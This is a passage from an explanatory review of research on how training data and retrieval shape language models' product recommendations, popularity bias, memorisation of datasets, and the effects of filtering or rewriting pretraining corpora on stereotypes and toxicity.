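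The share of links is an imperfect measure of harm, because an answer can cite a clinic to warn against it. But the range from 0.8% to 53% is still informative, because all six chatbots were asked the same questions and had access to largely the same web. Much of the difference must therefore come from how each one finds and chooses its sources, which developers could change without retraining a model.

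### What the law covers

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-written ones. Fines can exceed $50,000 per violation. The rule largely exempts sites that only host other people's reviews, but Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, whose ban on fake reviews took effect in April 2025, requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes. The British regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

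Early enforcement relied more on promises and warnings than on fines. In 2025, Google and Amazon each formally promised the British regulator that they would detect fake reviews and penalise those behind them. That December, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies.

Neither law regulates what goes into a training corpus, but the British ban also covers misleading information derived from reviews, which would plausibly include a shop's own AI summary. In the United States, Quan and Shen argue that overly positive summaries may count as deceptive under the FTC's general standard, which covers anything likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about a matter that affects a decision. The same standard would apply to a seller who posts a made-up sales figure, because the figure isn't a review.

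A chatbot developer is harder to hold responsible for a fake review its model learned from, because the developer neither bought nor published the review. If the shop removes the review, copies already in datasets remain.

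## Why models favour well-known brands and popular items

A brand may do well in a chatbot's recommendations simply because many people have written about it honestly for years, even without paid reviews.

### From frequency to preference

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences that name the best face cream for dry skin. Brand A appears in 400 of them, brand B in 100, and 500 small brands in one each. By the counting argument given earlier, a model that completes such a sentence from parametric memory should name A about 40% of the time and each small brand about 0.1% of the time, even though the small brands together fill half of the sentences. A small brand's chance may be even lower in practice, since Izzo found that models usually draw on other text instead of copying a continuation they saw only once. Decoding can also exaggerate A's lead, since a model that always picks its most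 likely answer will name A every time.

None of this arithmetic depends on how good the creams are. Still, popularity can be a fair sign of quality, because bad products tend to lose customers and millions of buyers will have exposed a brand's faults. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, acknowledge that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers, though they give no data on this. But how much people write about a brand also depends on its age, its advertising budget and the language its customers use. A model that learns only from how often a brand is mentioned can't separate its quality from these other factors.

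### Identical products with different names

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested how much a brand name alone affects a model's choice. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash were given lists of ten skincare products with the same rating, price, number of reviews and ingredients. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. If names made no difference, the models would choose the real brand 10% of the time. They chose it in all 670 trials, in English and in Chinese.

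A tiny preference would give the same result as an overwhelming one, because a shopper who trusts familiar names only slightly more will still choose them whenever everything else is equal. To measure how strong the preference was, Chu and Hou gave an invented brand a growing advantage over the real one.

| Advantage of the invented brand | Wins with no advantage | Wins with the smallest advantage tested | Wins with the largest | Estimated advantage needed to win half the time |
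|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 6.0% | 64.3% | 75.1% | 0.075 stars |
| Lower price | 3.6% | 66.8% | 81.5% | 7.3% discount |
| More reviews | 4.2% | 79.7% | 89.0% | 1.6 times as many |

Chu and Hou estimated the 0.075-star threshold by drawing a straight line between the results for no advantage and for the smallest advantage tested, which their figures imply was 0.1 stars. If the models simply choose the higher number, the true threshold could be lower.

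The estimate also pools three models that behaved differently. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. With Claude, it never won more than 42.5% of the time, even with a large rating advantage, so no rating advantage was enough for it to win half the time.

In another experiment, Chu and Hou varied the products' specifications, position in the list and brand over 14,395 trials. Specifications explained 82.4% of the variance in rank, position 6.5% and brand just 1.2%. Brand's share depends heavily on which products the researchers included. Products with excellent specifications came first under any name, and those with poor specifications came near the bottom, so brand had little effect on their rank. Among products with middling specifications, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 out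 of ten and the invented brands 5.6. Brand would have explained much more of the variance in a test limited to middling products, and many of the products a shopper compares are similar in quality.

Chu and Hou describe the brand name as a tiebreaker, and an experiment with several competing brands supports this. When one invented brand added a made-up clinical trial to its description, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. The share recovered to 55.0% when three rivals made such claims and to 93.8% when all nine did, as the claims stopped setting any one rival apart.

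Chu and Hou found the same pattern with USB cables and AA batteries, whose quality is easier to compare. Anker and Duracell won every trial in which the products had identical specifications. But an invented rival with a slightly higher rating won 43.4% of trials against Anker and 67.3% against Duracell.

### Which brands search chatbots name

Chu and Hou supplied the list of products, but in ordinary use a chatbot has to come up with the names itself. Monaco and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar 80 questions based on what people in Italy type into Google, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. They asked each question with and without web search, on its own and after each of three short descriptions of a buyer. Running each combination ten times gave 19,200 answers about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport.

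The researchers ranked 1,176 brands by how often Italians search for them on Google. The engines named or cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, which gave that fifth 28% to 56% of the mentions or citations, depending on the engine. Its share is probably higher across the whole market, because the sample leaves out brands that no engine mentioned at least five times.

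Web search made no measurable difference to the advantage of well-known brands, even though it gives the model information beyond its training data. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers out of 100 when the model didn't use web search, and 0.89 more when it did.

Part of the explanation is that the model decides what to search for. GPT-5.5 writes its first query before it has seen any results, and that query often contains brand names. Of the travel brands it mentioned, 45% of those in the most popular fifth were already in its first round of searches, compared with 7% of those in the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. Gemini searched in only 44% of the cases where it could, so many of its "with search" answers came from memory.

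However, equal slopes do not prove that the brands came from memory. Answers based on similar search queries tended to name similar brands, which suggests that search results influenced the choice. Popular brands also have more web pages about them, so search results can reproduce the imbalance the model learned in training.

Other kinds of retrieval can have the opposite effect. Chu and Hou built a simple system that gave the model only the five product descriptions, out of ten, that were most similar to the user's question. The real brand's description usually ranked eighth or ninth, so the system never retrieved it and the model never recommended it. When the system passed on all ten, the model again recommended the real brand every time. The system was minimal and used one similarity measure, so the result is weak evidence about commercial search, but it shows that retrieval can remove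 a brand advantage completely, even by accident.

In the Italian study, only adding a description of the buyer weakened the link with popularity. The slope was 0.98 without a description and 0.80 to 0.89 with one, although one of the three reductions was not statistically significant. Including a budget and some experience in the question narrows the choice, so the model is less likely to list the biggest names.

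Monaco and colleagues measured popularity by Google searches and did not count brand names in any corpus. Brands that people search for more probably appear more often in training data, but they may also be better.

### One page under several names

Monaco and colleagues ran a second experiment, this time without web search, to separate a brand's name from its merits. For each of 24 questions, they gave four models five real product pages to rank. They changed the names on one page and left every other word unchanged.

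The page ranked 3.21 out of five on average under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one, a drop of 0.44 places. Replacing the product's name accounted for about 0.14 of that drop, and replacing the brand's name for about 0.30. The drop appeared in all four models and all four sectors.

The researchers also put other real brands on the page. A little-known real brand ranked 0.19 places higher than an invented one, but any difference between famous and little-known brands was no larger than chance would explain.

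This seems to conflict with the first study, in which more popular brands appeared more often, but the difference between the tasks could explain it. To answer an open question, a model has to produce names from memory or put them into a search query, and it is more likely to produce frequent names. To rank five pages, it only has to compare names that someone else has supplied. Frequency in the corpus may therefore have more effect on which brands enter the list than on how the model ranks them.

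The second experiment has two weaknesses. When asked directly, the models correctly guessed the original brand from the rest of the page in 38% of cases, although this was unrelated to the size of the effect. An invented brand is also not quite the same as a new one, because a real start-up has customers and perhaps some press coverage, which a search engine could find.

### How far the two studies agree

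Both studies find that a familiar name helps when the content is the same, but the effect looks far larger in Chu and Hou's experiment, where the real brand won every time. This is probably because the studies used different material. Chu and Hou's products had short, identical specifications, so the name was almost the only basis for choosing. Monaco and colleagues kept the text of one page the same under different names, but that page competed with four full product pages that had their own features and prices, so the name was one consideration among dozens.

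A small bonus can produce both results. Suppose a model treats a familiar name as worth an extra 0.075 stars. The familiar brand then always beats a rival with the same rating. If the two products' ratings instead vary independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 stars, the familiar brand wins about 57% of the time instead of 50%.

Two studies together suggest that models respond much more to claims about a product than to writing style. Chu and Hou found that a product backed by a made-up clinical trial usually beat the real brand. Monaco and colleagues rewrote pages in three styles, including a more authoritative one, without changing any facts, and gained only 0.02 places. Adding claims may therefore help a new brand overcome this bonus, whether the claims are true or invented.

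### Stocks

Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, asked seven models of GPT-4o's generation for investment plans, varying the budget, investment length and risk tolerance. Microsoft was among the top three stocks by amount allocated for every model, and Apple was first or second for six of the seven. Qwen-Plus allocated 31.57% of its recommended stock investment to Apple.

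To measure concentration, the researchers used the Gini index. Put the $n$ products that a model ever recommended in order from smallest total to largest, and let $p_i$ be the share of all the money that goes to the $i$-th. Then

$$G=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,p_i-\frac{n+1}{n}$$

The index is 0 when every product gets the same amount and close to 1 when one gets everything. For amounts of money, it averaged about 0.94 across models and kinds of investment. Telling the models to be fair, or to think step by step, lowered it by only 0.02 on average.

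A high index does not show bias by itself, because the stock market is also very unequal. A fund that buys every company in proportion to its size puts far more into Apple than into a small manufacturer, and many advisers recommend such funds to ordinary investors. The main results don't include a comparison with such a fund. Qwen-Plus clearly put a larger share into Apple than the fund would, since Apple makes up less than a tenth of the value of the American stock market.

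The index also excludes products that a model never recommends. A model that always split the money equally among the same ten stocks would score 0, as if it had no bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had similar scores, 0.91 and 0.94, even though Claude recommended 2,961 different stocks and Gemini only 278.

Zhi and colleagues suggest that the cause is training data in which famous companies get most of the coverage. They did not test this, and a model could also have learned from sound financial writing that large companies are usually safer for a beginner.

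### Headlines

The evidence about training data is better for news, because the researcher had access to the data. In *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, Ishihara (2026) further trained Llama 3 8B on about 20 million reading sessions from Nikkei Online, a Japanese news service, to write the headline of the article a reader would open next. A headline that thousands of people clicked therefore appeared thousands of times in the training text.

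Ishihara then gave the model 193,815 different headlines and had it write the next one for each. The most common next headlines in the real sessions included 101,026 different titles, while the model produced only 20,689. A slightly garbled version of one popular headline, about whether our decisions are really our own, came up 25,840 times, or in 13% of the answers.

The model's always picking its most likely next token does not explain the narrowing, because the comparison also used only the most common next headline in the data for each starting headline. A model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would have written that headline each time, and so would have produced all 101,026.

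Ishihara's explanation is that the model memorises headlines it has seen often and then writes them in response to unrelated ones. Headlines that appeared more often in the sessions tended to be closer to what the model wrote, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.33 on two measures. Better-memorised headlines also came up more often, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.31. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation, so other causes must matter too. Ishihara describes the evidence as correlational.

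To test whether repetition was the cause, Ishihara trained another copy of the model on a set of sessions in which each next headline appeared only once. Its output contained nearly twice as many different headlines, but its correct predictions fell from 2,461 to 81. Removing the repeats also shrank the training set to about a hundredth of its size, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of having much less data.

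### What models remember about film ratings

Researchers often test recommenders on MovieLens-1M, a public file of a million film ratings by 6,040 people. If a model's training data included this file, the model may have learned from it which films are popular, and its test results may overstate how well it recommends.

In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) gave models a few example lines from the file and asked them to complete others.

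| Model | Gives a film's title from its ID number | Gives a user's details from the user's ID number | Gives the next film in a user's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 16.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.5% | 17.4% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.1% | 15.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 11.0% | 6.5% |

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They gave models every film in a user's record except the last and asked for the last one. Llama 8B got it right 0.03% of the time, Mistral 0.18% and GPT-OSS 120B 0.22%. A random guess among the file's 3,883 films would be right about 0.03% of the time.

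GPT-4o's 80.8% and these near-zero rates measure different things, and they come from different models, since He and colleagues did not test GPT-4o. The 80.8% is the share of film titles that GPT-4o could match to the file's ID numbers. That list has under 4,000 lines, and many tutorials and code examples have probably copied it. The near-zero rates measure whether a model can recall what one particular person watched, which is a single line among a million. A model can therefore memorise the list of films without memorising anybody's ratings.

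The last column in the table is closer to what He and colleagues tested, but its figures are still far higher than theirs. Llama 3.2 1B recalled only 2% of the film titles, yet it scored 6.5% on users' records, more than two-thirds of GPT-4o's score. A model that small is unlikely to have memorised tens of thousands of viewing records, so much of that column probably comes from guessing or from something in the prompt or scoring, not from memory.

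GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both remembered the popular films in a dataset better than the less popular ones. GPT-4o gave the right title for 89% of the most popular fifth and 64% of the least popular fifth, while Llama did so for 20% and 6%.

It is less clear how much this affects recommendations. In 28% of cases, GPT-4o's first suggestion was a film the user had rated, compared with 4% for the best conventional recommender. Di Palma and colleagues argue that memorisation inflates such scores, because models that have memorised more also recommend better. But Llama 3.3 70B made better recommendations than Llama 3.1 405B, despite having memorised about half as much on one of the three tests and less than half as much on the other two.

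Language models do not always favour popular items more than older systems do. Ishihara cites a finding by Lichtenberg and colleagues that a simple language-model recommender for films could show less popularity bias than conventional methods. Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* that GPT-4 matched or beat conventional recommenders while balancing novelty and diversity. They tested it on films, books and music, and discarded any suggestion that was not in the test catalogue. Conventional recommenders learn from clicks and ratings, which also favour popular items, so a language model can be less biased than they are and still favour popular items.

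### A possible bias towards existing plans

A model could also favour something merely because it already exists, which psychologists call status quo bias in people. Training text might contribute to this bias, since people probably write more about arrangements that exist than about ones that don't. As with brands, the preference can be reasonable, because an existing plan has been tested to some extent in practice and changing it has drawbacks.

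Researchers can test for the bias by asking about the same plan twice, describing it once as existing and once as new. A difference between the answers would show that the label matters, but not whether the bias came from web text, from raters who like cautious advice or from something else.

### When recommendations become the next data

If people buy what a model recommends, their purchases and reviews can become training data for its successor. Whether this makes a leading brand grow depends on how strongly the model responds to past popularity. Suppose two brands share a market, and the leader's share is $s$. If recommendations follow the $k$-th power of past share, and everybody follows them, the leader's next share is

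$$s'=\frac{s^k}{s^k+(1-s)^k}$$

With $k=2$ and a share of 60%, this gives $0.36/(0.36+0.16)$, or 69%. Repeating the calculation gives 84% and then 96%.

| Round | Recommendations follow the square of past share | The same, but half of the new data comes from people's own choices | Recommendations match past share | Recommendations follow the square root of past share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
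| 1 | 69% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 84% | 68% | 60% | 53% |
| 3 | 96% | 71% | 60% | 51% |

If people choosing for themselves keep splitting 60/40, as in the third column, the leader's share stops growing at 75% instead of approaching 100%. The last two columns show that a loop does not always strengthen the leader. The shares stay the same when $k$ is 1 and even out when $k$ is below 1.

The Italian results suggest that when chatbots list several brands, mentions rise much less than proportionally with popularity. By the slope that Monaco and colleagues measured, a tenfold increase in Google searches would raise a brand from 1% of answers to only about 1.9%. Popularity can have a far stronger effect when a system chooses a single product, as in Chu and Hou's trials, where the familiar brand was chosen every time. Shopping agents that buy one item for the user may therefore concentrate sales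 more than chatbots that offer a list.

Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, simulated such a loop with records of films, books and local businesses. They tested three ways of using a language model:

- writing profiles of users and items, which a conventional recommender then learns from;
- inventing extra purchases of items that have no buyers yet, to add to the training data;
- recommending items directly.

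In each of five rounds, the researchers added the recommended items to the data as if users had consumed them, then retrained the system. They measured popularity bias as the difference between the average popularity of the recommended items and that of the items people actually chose.

In the first round, the two systems that generated training content favoured popular items more than users did on all three datasets. The system that recommended items directly did not, and sometimes favoured them slightly less. That may be partly because 4% to 13% of the items it recommended did not exist. Over the five rounds, the gap between the systems' and users' preference for popular items generally grew.

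Park and colleagues then replaced half of the recommended items in each round with items people had really chosen. The biases weakened but did not disappear. With films, the direct recommender found 24% more of the items users really chose by the last round, whereas it had found up to 6% fewer when it learned only from its own output. It also relied less on its own earlier recommendations. One of these was the most heavily weighted item in the history of 86% to 92% of users before the change, and of 45% to 65% after it. Some of that drop is automatic, because the histories contained fewer of these recommendations.

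The simulation is deliberately harsh. Its main version assumes that users accept every recommendation, but real users ignore most of them. The direct recommender also ran on an old model with 6.7 billion parameters. Because of these limitations, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

A similar loop could affect whole corpora as machine-written text spreads across the web. Suppose a brand accounts for one in 100 recommendations, and a developer trains the next model on only 100 recommendations from the current one. The brand has a 37% chance of being missing from that sample ($0.99^{100}$), and if it is, no later model trained this way can recommend it. Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) called this kind of decline model collapse and found that rare parts of the original data tend to disappear first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*,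 found that keeping the original data limits the damage. In their mathematical model, error keeps growing if each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value if the output is added to the earlier data. Keeping the original data protects small brands already in it, but a brand founded later still has to get into the data some other way.

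## What filtering, rebalancing and rewriting the data achieve

Developers can try to improve a corpus before training by deleting bad text, changing how much of each kind of text it contains, or rewriting parts of it. Because it is expensive to train separate models to test each change, most of the evidence about these methods comes from models far smaller than commercial chatbots.

### Six changes to one small corpus

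In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) kept costs low by training small models in the style of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. Their 100-million-word corpus included children's books, subtitles, transcripts of adults talking to children, and Wikipedia articles. Classifiers still labelled 3.39% of its sentences toxic (insulting, obscene or threatening) or hateful. The researchers read 200 of these sentences and agreed with the vast majority of the labels.

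One experiment trained a model on a corpus with the toxic sentences deleted. A control model was trained on a corpus with the same number of harmless sentences deleted. For a third model, Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each toxic sentence, with instructions to keep its meaning.

Other changes dealt with gender. Words for men made up 2.07% of the corpus and words for women 1.03%. Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of every sentence that contains a gendered word, with the gender swapped. In the earlier nurse example, 90 sentences with "she" and 10 with "he" become 100 of each, so by the counting argument the model should give the two pronouns equal probabilities. The copies made the corpus 59% bigger, so a control run used the same number of copies without the gender swap.

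Perturbation augmentation changes the people in the existing text instead of adding copies. A language model processed the corpus in short passages and changed a person's gender or race in 85% of them. In one, a girl called Catherine became a boy called Cameron.

The researchers measured bias by averaging scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and language skill with tests of grammar and basic knowledge of the world.

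| Change to the corpus | Measured bias | Language skill |
|---|---|---|
| Delete toxic sentences | Clear fall | Slight fall |
| Delete as many harmless sentences | No comparable fall | Same slight fall |
| Rewrite toxic sentences | Small fall | Slight rise |
| Add gender-swapped copies | Clear fall | Slower at first, then near the original |
| Add plain duplicates | Small fall | About the same as with swapped copies |
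| Change gender or race at random | Larger fall than with swapped copies | Slight rise |

The controls matter because weaker models tend to show less bias on stereotype tests. Across 16 standard models, Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between language skill and bias. Deleting toxic sentences reduced bias more than deleting harmless ones, even though both hurt the model's language skill equally, so the loss of skill can't explain the drop in bias.

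Toxic sentences probably mention women, ethnic groups and religions more often than random harmless ones do, so deleting them removes many mentions of these groups along with the insults. The loss of those mentions could also explain the result. A stricter control would delete harmless sentences about the same groups.

The researchers suggest that rewriting helped so little because Llama's rewrites added the model's own style and biases to the corpus. The instruction to preserve meaning may also have limited the improvement. If a crude sentence calls a group lazy, a faithful rewrite makes the same claim in politer language, so the group's name is still associated with the word "lazy".

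Gender swapping has drawbacks that these tests would not detect. "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" becomes false when "man" replaces "woman". An even split between "he" and "she" for nurses does not match the real workforce, so it reflects a decision about how a model should write. Swapping gender also does not directly address stereotypes of religion or age.

It is also uncertain whether the results apply to chatbots, which are vastly larger and predict the next word instead of filling gaps. To justify using small models, Trhlik and colleagues applied several existing debiasing methods to their model and to BERT, and reported a correlation of 0.98 between the effects. However, they calculated it using the combination of bias and skill on which the two models agree best, which inflates the correlation when there are so few methods. Those methods also act on a finished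 model, not on the corpus it first learned from. The researchers recommend using small models to find promising methods for others to test on larger ones.

### Rewriting to remove insults

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, got better results from rewriting, but they measured toxic output instead of stereotypes. They trained a small model on hate speech, then had a larger model rewrite that hate speech. At each step, the system lowered the scores of the words that the hate-speech model favoured much more than the larger one did. It produced several rewrites of each text and kept the one with the highest value of

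$$\lambda(1-t)+(1-\lambda)s$$

where $t$ is the rewrite's toxicity according to a classifier, $s$ its similarity in meaning to the original, and $\lambda$ the weight given to avoiding toxicity.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, on the rewritten text reduced the chance that at least one of its 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic from 42% to 18%. Three models with around 7 billion parameters also improved. However, the same classifier helped to choose the rewrites and scored the models' output, so the models may partly have learned to avoid text that this particular classifier rates as toxic. The models had also already been pretrained on ordinary text, so the experiment does not test the effect of rewriting a whole pretraining corpus.

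This result is compatible with the weak effect on stereotypes in the smaller models, since a rewrite can remove the insulting words from a claim without changing the claim. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a more ambitious method, in which a model rephrases harmful web pages and explains their potential harms. The method is meant to keep historical and scientific information that deletion would lose. It might also weaken stereotypes, because the added explanation can contradict the original claim.

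### Sources and quality filters

Most developers choose sources and filters to make a model more capable, with no particular stereotype in mind. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 such data recipes, which differed in their sources, quality filters and the proportions in which they mixed two corpora. Each recipe produced a model with a billion parameters.

Stereotype scores moved by a few percentage points, in no consistent direction. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 in another. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but race scores rose on one test and fell on the other.

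Mixing corpora gave no clearer pattern. StereoSet scores were 61.0%, 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9% for models trained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered web corpus, with Dolma making up the rest. Chance could produce most of this variation. The standard deviation on StereoSet was 0.84 points among the ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. With that much random variation, the highest and lowest of five scores would typically differ by about 2 points, and here they differ by 2.5. The comparison is rough because the Pythia models were smaller and from a different family.

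The recipes probably had so little effect because none of them targeted the word patterns behind stereotypes. A filter that removes spam or favours educational pages leaves in plenty of sentences that call a nurse "she", whereas gender swapping changes those sentences.

Quality filters do not reliably remove harmful text either. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested two on text from Common Crawl. One, trained to recognise pages like Wikipedia's, kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that harm filters had flagged. The other, which used web pages popular on Reddit as its standard, kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both therefore kept flagged sentences more often than unflagged ones.

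For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on corpora filtered in different ways. Removing low-quality documents improved performance on most tasks but made the models write more toxic text. Books help explain why, since they were among the best-written documents in the corpus and also the most toxic.

Choosing sources for one purpose can make a model weaker in other areas. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built a corpus entirely from public-domain and openly licensed text, then filtered it and adjusted the proportions of its 30 sources. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well overall as older models trained with similar amounts of computing power. They did well on academic knowledge but lagged on some tests of everyday common sense, probably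 because the corpus contains few personal blogs and few pages about hobbies or sport.

### Whom harm filters remove

Harm filters look for offensive content directly, using either lists of banned words or classifiers. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how often such filters and the two quality filters removed mentions of named people. They looked up each person's gender and origin in a database, and classed people from former colonies, and some ethnic minorities in Western countries, as "post-colonial".

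| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

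All three harm filters in the table removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, and the researchers conclude that such filters make women's underrepresentation worse. The effect was small in their counts, however, and most of the imbalance was already in the crawl. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with the list of sexual words, which had the largest effect of the three harm filters. The Reddit-based quality filter raised women's share to 24.7%.

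Some of the gender gap also comes from pornography. Among Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor". Many developers would want to remove those pages, but filtering by a word list cannot separate them from sex education pages.

The choice of filter matters because different filters remove different text. The profanity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. One word list mostly caught pornography, while another caught racist and misogynist terms.

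In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Dolma's classifier had flagged a sentence describing how to examine a wart, which one of the students wanted to keep for people with the condition.

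The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% is not an estimate for flagged text in general. The annotators agreed 85% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. Their standard was also unusually permissive. One argued for keeping an escort service's advertisement because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, and a developer could reasonably disagree.

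The study also reports that filters and guardrails flag some groups too often.

| People mentioned | List of sexual words | Dolma's toxicity classifier | List of slurs | Llama Guard (a guardrail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 21.5% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 3.5% | 38.1% |
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 6.0% | 19.4% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 6.0% | 30.1% |
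| Central Americans | 99.3% | 8.1% | 0.2% | 95.9% |

These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. The 99.3% figure means that nearly every flagged sentence about Central Americans contained a word from the sexual list, not that the filters delete 99.3% of all sentences about them. In the 2025 study, the same list removed no more than 4.2% of any group's mentions. To find out how much more often filters flag transgender people overall, the researchers would have to include the sentences that no filter flagged.

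Almost all of the excess comes from the filter that uses a list of sexual words. Dolma's classifier flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people, and Central Americans much less often than most other groups. C4's developers used the list of sexual words, which also removed many documents in African American Language. Developers could avoid much of this damage with a filter that takes context into account.

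### The case for keeping some toxic text

Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of training data made models write less of it, but also made them worse at identifying it and at answering questions in general. The models may be worse at identifying toxic text because they have seen little of it. This is a serious drawback for content moderators, who need models that recognise abuse.

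In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that some toxic training data can make the finished model less toxic. They trained versions of OLMo 1B on a constant amount of text from C4, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice with different random seeds.

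They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal values that corresponds to toxicity and shifts those values in the opposite direction as the model writes. The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan posts and models trained on data with 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a lower loss means better prediction of ordinary web text.

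| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Tuning on preference data (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
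| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the one trained without them, but after every treatment it was less toxic. The benefit was large for steering and DPO but small for tuning on example answers. With steering, toxicity was lowest at a 4chan share of 10% and rose again at higher shares.

Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity with the same internal values as unrelated ideas, so steering against toxicity also disturbs those ideas. They think more examples give toxicity a more distinct representation. Consistent with this, simple classifiers using the models' internal values detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in a model trained with 25% 4chan posts than in one trained with none.

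Strong steering cut the toxicity score to 2.6 but raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the model gave the typical token only a little over half its earlier probability. Weak steering is the better result because it cut toxicity to 16.3 with almost no increase in loss.

The experiment also lacks a control for the extra text. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so models with more 4chan posts trained on more data in total and on more informal conversation. Training another model on C4 and harmless forum posts would have shown how much of the benefit came from toxicity itself. The models had only a billion parameters and trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, and the researchers do not present 10% as a rule for larger models.

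C4 is also unusually clean, whereas most web corpora already contain some toxic text, so the result supports keeping some toxic pages more than it supports adding 4chan posts. It doesn't contradict the finding that deleting toxic sentences lowered stereotype scores, because Trhlik and colleagues tested their models without any such treatment after training.

### Removing a whole subject

The effect of filtering also depends on what developers want to remove. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine while still letting them learn related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons.

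The researchers tried removing individual medical tokens as well as whole documents that a classifier labelled medical. With token removal, a news article about farming might lose a sentence about a disease and keep the rest. In one version, the model could still read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than removing documents did.

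Filtering medical content out of the training data worked better as models grew. An unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the largest trained with document filtering. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and were not noticeably worse on subjects outside biology and medicine.

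However, when asked about common health problems, the models sometimes gave fluent but entirely false answers instead of indicating that they lacked the information. Deleting a subject from the training data to remove its errors can therefore create new ones, because this also removes accurate text.

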